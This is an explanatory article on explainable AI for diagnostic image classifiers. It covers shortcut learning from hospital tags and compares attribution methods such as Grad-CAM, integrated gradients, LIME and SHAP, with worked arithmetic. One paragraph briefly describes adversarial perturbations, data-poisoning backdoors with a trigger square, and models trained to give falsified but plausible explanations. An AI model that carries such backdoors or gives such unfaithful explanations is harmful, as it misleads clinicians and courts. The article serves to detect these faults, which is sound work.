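# Explainable AI for detecting faults and improving transparency in medical and forensic diagnostic models

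## Diagnostic image classifiers and what it means to explain them

A diagnostic image classifier is a computer model that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each label its developers have chosen, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The developers supply many labelled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the scores fit the labels. Because nobody writes the rules that lead from image to score, even the developers of a very accurate model may be unable to explain why a particular image got a particular score. Explainable AI is the field that tries to provide such explanations.

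Hospitals already use these classifiers. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in reading mammograms, finding lung nodules and flagging bleeding inside the skull. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) counted the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market by 5 December 2025. He found studies of outcomes such as death or readmission for only three of them. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. In forensic medicine, researchers have trained similar classifiers to estimate a person's age from X-rays of bones and teeth, and to read CT scans of the dead.

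### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Hospital films are large, so developers usually shrink them first. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) shrank theirs to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers, and fed these to a convolutional neural network, a common design for medical images.

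The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is high wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the weights (a bright edge, say). The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, and later layers come to respond to larger and more complicated patterns. By the last convolutional layer of the network that Zech and colleagues used, the film has become a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, the activations, which measure how strongly various learned patterns occur in that part of the film. In the simplest arrangement the network averages each activation over the 49 cells and takes a weighted sum:

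s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the averaged activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights for one label, b is a constant, and s is the class score for that label. A last step turns the score into a probability. For a yes-or-no label the usual formula is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. When only one of several labels can apply, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting probability is a rescaled score and may not match how often patients given that probability have the disease.

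Training sets the weights by comparing the network's probabilities with the correct labels, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times over the whole collection of images. Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label.

The network that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 of these adjustable numbers. Anyone with the file can print them all, but they have no labels to explain what they represent. In a traditional risk score, a doctor can see how many points are added for age over 65 or rapid breathing, because each coefficient belongs to a quantity that people already understand. A weight in a network multiplies an activation that nobody has named, and that activation depends on many earlier weights. Under guidelines for clinical prediction models,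 researchers should report every feature and its coefficient, a degree of transparency that Zech and colleagues called "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning". In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) trace the difficulty to human perception. People can take in a picture or a sentence directly, but not a point in a space of more than three dimensions, and a list of activations is such a point.

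### A hospital tag that goes with the disease

Suppose developers train a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first treats many severely ill inpatients, and its staff place a metal tag in the corner of each X-ray's field of view. The second sees few cases of pneumonia and uses no tag. The tag is therefore correlated with pneumonia in the training images. Because it has no medical connection to the disease, it is a spurious signal, and a classifier that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

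Ordinary testing will not catch this. Developers normally set aside part of their images at random before training and measure accuracy on that part, so the test films come from the same two hospitals and carry the same tags. Say there are 1,000 test films, half of them tagged, with pneumonia in 450 of the tagged films and 50 of the untagged ones. A classifier that responds to the tag and nothing else gets 900 right. At a third hospital, where nobody uses the tag, the same classifier answers "no pneumonia" every time and misses every case. (If only one patient in a hundred there has pneumonia, its accuracy will be 99%, so even a test at the new hospital can mislead when accuracy is the only figure anyone looks at.)

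The example simplifies what Zech and colleagues found. They gathered 158,323 films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. They trained a network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. Heatmaps showed it responding strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

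The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the pneumonia classifiers separate films with the disease from films without it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from both hospitals, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone, and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The pooled AUC is higher than the other two because pooling adds comparisons between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other, and knowing the hospital makes those much easier. Ranking the films by hospital, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

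This could still be a coincidence in these collections, so Zech and colleagues built artificial ones. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate in the training films | AUC on new films from the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
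| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the classifier performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it performed on images from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier was using the hospital as a shortcut.

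The signal that identified the hospital also extended beyond the tag. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, probably because of differences in equipment and image processing. Cropping the corners would therefore not have fixed these classifiers. The tag is still a good example because everyone can see it and agree that it has no medical meaning.

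*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook for students of medical imaging, gives a cleaner demonstration, though a toy one. It puts a bright square in one corner of every pneumonia film and in the opposite corner of every normal film. A small classifier trained on the marked films scored 100% on marked test films but 67.1% on the same films without marks, where an ordinary classifier scored 87.5%. The notebook's other figures imply that about 62% of the test films show pneumonia, so 67.1% is little better than always answering "pneumonia". This was a single run, and the artificial marker matched the label perfectly, which real spurious signals rarely do.

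The problem persists in newer and larger models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs of shortcuts in a model that learned from both X-rays and medical text, alongside AUCs as high as 0.905. Testing at an outside hospital helps, but it can miss some spurious signals. As Zech and colleagues pointed out, some of these signals come from medical practice that is the same everywhere, such as the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the tube could perform well at every hospital but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

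### Accident and manipulation

The tag classifier's reliance on the tag was unintended, but other faults are deliberate. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, sometimes too small to see, that makes the classifier err. Someone with access to the training data can also plant a backdoor, for example by adding films that carry a small white square (the trigger) and the label "no pneumonia". The trained classifier then labels any film with the square "no pneumonia". Explanations can be falsified too, so that the heatmaps highlight the lungs while the classifier still relies on the tag. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe an experiment by Wiegreffe and Pinter in which a text-processing model, trained for the purpose, copied another model's answers but gave different explanations for them.

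A backdoor and a shortcut both tie the score to a mark without medical meaning, but they affect test accuracy differently. The hospital tag, a shortcut, inflates the accuracy because it is also present in the test films. A backdoor's trigger is normally absent from them, because only the attacker knows what it is, so the accuracy looks ordinary.

### What kind of explanation

An explanation can be any output meant to show why a classifier gave a particular result or how it behaves in general. These outputs vary widely, and three distinctions matter for nearly every claim about them.

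**Post hoc or by design.** A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished classifier that was not built to be understood, such as a heatmap of the regions that raised the tag classifier's pneumonia score. A classifier is interpretable by design when its calculation passes through parts that a person can inspect. For example, it might first rate named findings, such as "cloudy area in the lower left lung", and then add up the ratings. Holzinger and colleagues give linear regression and decision trees as typical interpretable methods, and wrote in 2019 that the most accurate methods were often the least transparent. Durak and colleagues report that researchers increasingly contest this trade-off.

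A classifier designed to be interpretable may not be interpretable in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a component of many language models. Researchers had read attention weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Likewise, if an X-ray classifier's rating for "cloudy area" rises whenever the tag is present, the classifier still uses the shortcut, even though the sum is easy to read.

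An explanation can cover one image or the whole model. For example, "the top corner raised the score of this film" explains one image, while "the tag raises the pneumonia score across the whole collection" explains the model. A shortcut, such as relying on the tag, is a property of the whole model, and a single image may not reveal it. A radiologist who checks the heatmaps of five untagged films could easily see nothing odd.

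An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier actually used, and plausible if it looks right to a human expert. Suppose a classifier's score for a chest film came from a tag on the film. A heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful but implausible, while one that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful heatmap more worrying, because nobody can distinguish it from a sound explanation by looking at it.

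Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them. They imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

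The remaining way to check an explanation is to test its consequences. If the heatmap highlights the tag, covering the tag should lower the score, and covering a patch the heatmap leaves dark should change the score little. Even this test shows only a degree of faithfulness, because any explanation simple enough to read approximates the network and will be wrong for some images. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

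### Who needs the explanation

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) starts from the view that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying who has to interpret it. The paper sorts people by role, from those who build a system to those affected by its decisions. For diagnostic and forensic classifiers, four kinds of reader matter most.

The developer wants to find faults and repair them. The explanation doesn't have to be polished, and one that shows the classifier relying on the tag is more useful than one that makes the classifier look good. Developers can also do things that the other readers usually cannot, such as retraining the classifier or running it on thousands of altered films.

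The clinician has little time and needs to know whether to act on the classifier's score for one patient's film. A faithful heatmap that highlights the corner of the film is a useful warning. A heatmap that highlights the lung is harder to use, because a good classifier should produce one but a misleading explanation could look the same.

A forensic examiner reports findings to other people, often long after the event and with no chance to see how the patient fares. The examiner must be able to show that the method works on material like the specimen at hand, and how often it goes wrong. (Tomsett and colleagues use "examiner" for someone who audits a system. A forensic examiner who runs a classifier on a case would be an "operator" in their scheme.)

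The court has to decide whether to hear the evidence and how much weight to give it, usually without technical training and with one side arguing that the classifier is wrong. Plausibility is most dangerous in court. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The defendant's lawyers need enough access to the system to show that the explanation is false.

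One person can hold several of these roles. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role conflates what they know with what they need. A radiologist who helps build a classifier, uses it on the ward and later testifies about it will want a different explanation for each task.

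## Attribution maps that show which parts of an image raised the score

An attribution map is a heatmap that shows how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to a class score. Developers can compute one by working backwards from the score through the network's layers, which requires access to the network's weights. They can also alter parts of the image and record how the score changes, which only requires being able to run the classifier. A hospital that has bought a classifier without access to its weights can usually use only the second method.

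Attribution methods define responsibility for the score in different ways, so two correctly computed maps of the same film can disagree. Testing whether a map is faithful to the model takes separate experiments.

### The input gradient

Imagine a classifier that multiplied each pixel by a fixed weight and added up the results. The size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for very small changes to one particular image it behaves almost as if it were. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to rank the pixels of an image. Near an image I₀ the class score S is approximately

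S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each number in w is a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2. One backward pass through the finished network, similar to the calculation that adjusts the weights during training, gives the gradient for every pixel. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped each gradient's sign and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three colour gradients at each pixel.

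The method takes one image and one label and returns a full-resolution map, using about as much computation as a single training step. Because the map omits the gradient's sign, a bright spot could mark a place where extra brightness raises the score or one where it lowers it. The maps may also fail to distinguish between labels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared several kinds of pixel-level gradient map on a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the maps for "dog" and "cat" were nearly identical. Maps for a chest X-ray that shows both pneumonia and fluid around the lung could have the same problem.

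There is a deeper fault, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrated with a network of a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x is the brightness of the hospital tag and f is the score. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. On a film where x = 2, making the tag slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the map doesn't highlight the tag, even though removing it would take the score from 1 to 0. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but a reader of the map usually wants to know how much the tag's presence affects the score.

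### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where the activations respond to larger patterns but still have a position in the image. Call the grid of activations for one learned pattern a feature map, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, by averaging the gradient of the class score over all Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

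It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative entry with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2. The first responds to the metal tag and has found it at the top left. The second responds to clear, air-filled lung and has found some at the bottom right. With the top row written first,

A¹ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], with α₁ = 0.8

A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with α₂ = −0.3

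The weighted sum is [[0.8, 0], [0, −0.6]], and the last step turns it into [[0.8, 0], [0, 0]].

The finished map shows the tag but not the clear lung, which counted against pneumonia by 0.6. The clear lung's cell now looks the same as the two cells where the network found nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues deleted the negative entries because they probably belong to other categories in the picture, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating the object. That makes sense for a picture of a dog beside a cat. In diagnosis, however, evidence against a disease is part of the reasoning, and a doctor who sees only the evidence for it cannot tell how close the decision was. A developer can recover the evidence against the disease by computing a second map for the opposite label. If the classifier has only one score, the developer can compute the second map from that score with its sign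 flipped, which in this example gives [[0, 0], [0, 0.6]].

Grad-CAM is exact, except for the deletion, on the simple network design described earlier, which averages each feature map over its 49 cells and takes a weighted sum of the averages. The gradient at every cell of feature map k is wₖ/49, so αₖ is also wₖ/49, and before the deletion the entries of the Grad-CAM map add up to the class score minus the constant b. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM reduces in this case to class activation mapping, an older method that works only on networks built this way. When more layers lie between the last convolutional layer and the score, αₖ is a linear approximation of what those layers do.

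Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it adds almost no computation to running the classifier, but its maps are coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. With a coarser 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 film. Software enlarges and smooths the grid, which makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. If a small nodule and the rib next to it fall in the same bright cell, a reader can't tell which one raised the score. Selvaraju and colleagues suggested sharpening the enlarged map by multiplying it by a pixel-level gradient map, but the added detail comes from a method that barely separates one label from another.

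Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, measured how well attribution maps line up with tumours. They trained three convolutional networks and made maps using Grad-CAM and two refinements of it, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM. They then compared the maps with outlines that experts had drawn on 384 X-rays of bone tumours. For each map, they took the 15% of pixels with the highest values and divided the area these pixels shared with the tumour by the total area that the pixels and tumour covered together. No combination of network and method averaged more than 0.095, where 1 is a perfect match.

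Much of that is due to the measure. In the training films, two thirds of the tumours covered 2.1% of the X-ray or less. Even if the hottest 15% of the pixels contained all of a tumour that size, the score would be only about 0.14. Jones Ortega and colleagues also used a looser measure, which separates the networks better. They counted the films in which at least one pixel inside the tumour reached half of the map's maximum. This happened in 78% to 87% of films for two of the networks, depending on the method, but in only 23% to 24% for the third, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which was also the most accurate. ConvNeXt-Tiny may have used parts of the film outside the tumour, or the maps may have misplaced the parts it did use. Overlap does not show which of these happened, and Jones Ortega and colleagues say that it does not measure faithfulness.

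They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the outlines, which makes weak and strong maps look alike. In the example above, the top-left cell would go from 0.8 to 1, but so would a cell of 0.008 if it were the highest in its map. The colours of a rescaled heatmap only show how much the regions of one film mattered relative to each other, so a doctor can't use them to compare two patients.

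### Integrated gradients

In abdominal CT, class activation maps can highlight dense bone in the same way as a kidney stone. In *StoneXAI-Net*, Karthick and Chowdhary (2026) therefore used anatomical rules to discount bone when they turned such maps into training targets for a second network. They audited the results with a different method, integrated gradients, to avoid judging the maps against themselves.

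Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve the flat-score problem. The user picks a baseline image x′ that stands for "nothing there", often a completely black one. The software then fades from the baseline to the real image x in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages them. The attribution of pixel i is that average multiplied by how far the pixel has moved:

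IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output being explained and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). For the tag with brightness 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 in the first half of the fade and 0 in the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the tag's attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in the score.

In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Users can check the arithmetic by looking up the two scores and comparing their difference with the sum, which should match. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. Each step is a forward and a backward pass, so a map takes up to a few hundred times as much computation as a plain gradient.

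The map shows both positive attributions, for pixels that raised the score, and negative ones, for pixels that lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes, and it picked out a few small areas that looked like retinal lesions. Attributions were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, and the researchers took this to mean that the network focused on the boundary.

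The choice of baseline is the method's weak point. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal. They warn that a near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could perturb a picture of something else until it scored zero, and the attributions would then reflect features of that picture. For ordinary photographs, a black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, but they give different maps.

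A black baseline is especially awkward for X-rays. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and one sign of a collapsed lung is a dark space where lung tissue should be. A black baseline will give that space too little attribution relative to bright objects such as bones, tubes and metal tags. A white baseline reverses the bias. Neither is wrong, but a map is hard to interpret unless its maker states the baseline.

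The straight fade from the baseline to the image is also a choice, since any path that moves steadily between them gives a complete set of attributions, and different paths give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats two interchangeable inputs equally.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took another approach, which needs no baseline image. The class score starts out as a quantity of "relevance" at the output, and each layer hands all of it down to the layer below until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same throughout:

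f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels)

A unit k in the network divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed to it. If input i has activation aᵢ and the connection has weight wᵢₖ, then i receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, which sum to 2, the first input receives 2 × 3/2 = 3 and the second receives 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. Negative relevance marks evidence against the label. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes such maps for tissue slides, with evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. The clear lung in the Grad-CAM example would have stayed visible on such a map.

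The division causes trouble when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.99 and the unit still had relevance 2, its inputs would receive 600 and −598. The usual remedy is to add a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator. In the tissue-slide work, ε was 1 in the final layer, which would give the inputs in this extreme case about 5.94 and −5.92. These values are much smaller, but they sum to only 0.02, so nearly all of the relevance is lost and the map no longer accounts for the score.

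Bach and colleagues said they had defined a set of constraints that many different rules satisfy. They give an example of a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but is useless because it makes every pixel count as evidence for the final answer. In practice, developers choose a rule for each kind of layer. The tissue-slide work used one rule for its convolutional layers and another for its last layer. Producing a map then takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

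Sundararajan and colleagues object that attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation depend on how a network is wired. They built two small networks that return the same output for every possible input, and the method gave them different attributions. Gradients and integrated gradients always give such networks the same attributions. The objection matters if an attribution is supposed to describe which inputs drive the output, because two networks that compute the same function should then get the same map. A developer who wants to trace the calculation inside one specific network might not mind the difference.

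### Occlusion

The simplest way to find out whether part of an image matters to a model is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A region can therefore produce strong activity inside a network with little influence on the answer.

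Occlusion needs only the image and the classifier, and it measures each value on the map directly by covering part of the image and running the classifier again. This makes it slow. Moving a 32 × 32 pixel square across a 224 × 224 pixel film in steps of 8 pixels takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs. The size of the square also affects the map, since a small one may cover only part of a finding and a large one blurs neighbouring findings together.

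The method can also miss a signal that appears in several places. In the NIH films, most areas were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Covering one area leaves the others visible, so the score may hardly move and the map may stay dark everywhere, even though the classifier relies heavily on which hospital a film came from.

The score may also change merely because the classifier wasn't trained on images with a grey square in them, which no scanner produces. On an X-ray, a grey patch over a dark lung could even resemble the cloudy area that the classifier is meant to detect. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gap with realistic content from an image-generating model. This removes the unnatural block but makes the map depend on a second model, which might fill the gap with either healthy or diseased lung.

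### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers many regions at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method for text and images.

1. An algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colour or texture.
2. The software makes many copies of the image and greys out a random set of superpixels in each. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels remain.
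3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. The software fits a linear formula, g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ, that predicts the scores from the lists. The weight of a superpixel is its attribution.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, D is the distance between that copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. Copies that closely resemble the original count most, because the formula only has to hold in its neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many superpixels may have a weight (10 in their image example), so that people can take in the result.

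*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* gives the default settings in Ribeiro and colleagues' software as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies. Fifty superpixels can be present or absent in about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the copies are a tiny sample, and a second run will draw a different one. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to keep this noise small. Ten years later, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions that the explanations may be sensitive to the choice of settings. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes per image for a large network. Hardware is much faster now, but running the network on 1,000 copies still takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it once.

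The division into superpixels determines what LIME can find. Its regression works on these regions, not on individual pixels, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out formally. If the hospital tag and part of the shoulder fall in the same superpixel, LIME cannot score them separately, however many altered copies of the image it tests. The default algorithm, Quick-Shift, groups pixels by local similarity and has no information about anatomy. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) examines whether other algorithms would change the explanations. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that the divisions can be misleading on medical images such as photographs of skin lesions, and that image noise can change the size of the regions a lot. It therefore lets the user draw the regions by hand. A dermatologist could then outline the border of a mole, but the explanation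 can only test the regions that the dermatologist thought to draw.

Like occlusion, LIME produces unnatural images, and its images are even less natural because it covers many patches at a time. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) blacks out superpixels in images of stained tissue, which produces pictures unlike any slide a pathologist would see.

Some signals are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of superpixels can explain. A difference in contrast or processing between two hospitals' scanners poses the same problem in medical images. A linear formula can also fit badly where the classifier's behaviour is complicated. Unlike most of the other methods, LIME lets users detect a poor fit, because the software can report how closely the formula predicted the scores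 of the altered copies.

### SHAP and Shapley values

Covering one region at a time misses the effects of regions in combination. LIME accounts for combinations by fitting a formula, but the user has to choose its weighting. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) replaces that choice with a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as the players and the classifier's output as the payout.

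In a hypothetical film with two parts, the lung and the tag, the classifier's score is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the lung alone, 0.7 with the tag alone and 0.9 with both. We add the parts one at a time, in each possible order, and record how much the score rises at each step.

| Order | Rise when the lung is added | Rise when the tag is added |
|---|---|---|
| Lung first, then tag | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
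| Tag first, then lung | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and three quarters of that rise came from a piece of metal.

For n parts, the same average can be written as a sum over every set S of parts that leaves out part i:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those parts come before i.

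The order made no difference in the table because the lung and the tag acted independently. If either part alone is enough for a high score, the score is 0.1 with neither and 0.9 with the lung, the tag or both. Covering only the lung or only the tag then leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives both of them zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever part comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.4. This makes Shapley values better than occlusion for finding shortcuts, which often duplicate information in the anatomy.

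Lundberg and Lee justify using Shapley values with a uniqueness result. Among explanations that add up contributions, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions sum to the output, a missing part gets nothing, and a part's share never falls when the classifier changes so that the part counts for more. Other methods whose contributions sum to the output are not therefore wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the input with value 1, since raising the other would not increase the score. The Shapley calculation splits the score equally, since both inputs are needed for a score above 0. They considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

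Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for real images. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations, but if each pixel in a 100 by 100 image is treated separately, even a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's regression with a weighting they derived to produce Shapley values, but it still needs many runs. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), it also assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear.

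Neither assumption fits the tagged films, because tags and diseased lungs appeared together. Scoring "the tag alone" also requires someone to decide what a chest film without a lung looks like. The score would differ depending on whether the lung was replaced with a grey area, a blurred one or a piece of another patient's film, so the 0.7 in the example depends on a choice that the formula doesn't specify.

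### Vision transformers

Most of these methods date from a time when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and mixes information among all the patches in layer after layer. Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations from a convolutional layer. A developer can put the patches' numbers back in their original positions and treat them as feature maps, but after many rounds of mixing, the numbers at one position may describe something elsewhere in the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs new rules for the mixing steps. The input gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP work unchanged because none of them depends on the type of layer.

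Transformers compute attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on each of the others, and these weights can be plotted as a heatmap without further calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already argued that attention weights gave an incomplete picture of an earlier type of text network that used attention, because information could also reach the output by other routes. A vision transformer likewise passes each patch's own numbers forward alongside the mixed ones, and an attention map leaves out that route.

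### How often researchers use each method

*A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covered 127 studies, published between 2015 and 2025, that classified ordinary photographs of the mouth. Only 47 (37%) used any explanation method.

| Method | Studies (of 127) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31 |
| Attention maps | 5 |
| Saliency maps | 3 |
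| SHAP | 3 |
| LIME | 1 |

Grad-CAM accounts for two thirds of the studies that used an explanation method, although some studies may appear in more than one row. It suits convolutional networks, which 115 of the 127 studies used, and it takes little compute. It may become less dominant as researchers adopt transformers, which appeared in 25 studies, mostly from 2024 onwards.

These figures cover only one area of medical imaging, and a single reviewer selected the studies. Broader reviews reach similar conclusions but don't give comparable counts. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls saliency maps the most widely used type of explanation in radiology and lists Grad-CAM among the most common ways to make them. Jones Ortega and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that visual explanations still dominate in diagnostic radiology.

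The rows of the table add up to fewer than 47, so studies probably seldom compared several methods on the same image. That is a pity, because disagreement between maps is informative. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats small differences as normal, but advises the radiologist to consult validation data and contact the vendor if one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the film. Choosing the map that matches the radiologist's own reading would defeat the purpose of checking.

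## Explanations by concepts, examples, altered images and written reasons

An attribution map shows where in an image the evidence for a class score lies, but not which feature of that area mattered. Suppose a map of a skin photograph highlights the edge of a mole. The classifier may have responded to an irregular border, the colour, a hair lying across the skin or a ruler beside the mole, and the map could look the same in every case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that people usually want to know whether a concept such as "ruler" mattered, and which of two concepts mattered more. A concept can also be tested on a whole class of images, while a map covers only one.

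### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user choose a concept and define it with example images. Testing whether a skin classifier is sensitive to the concept "ruler" takes four steps.

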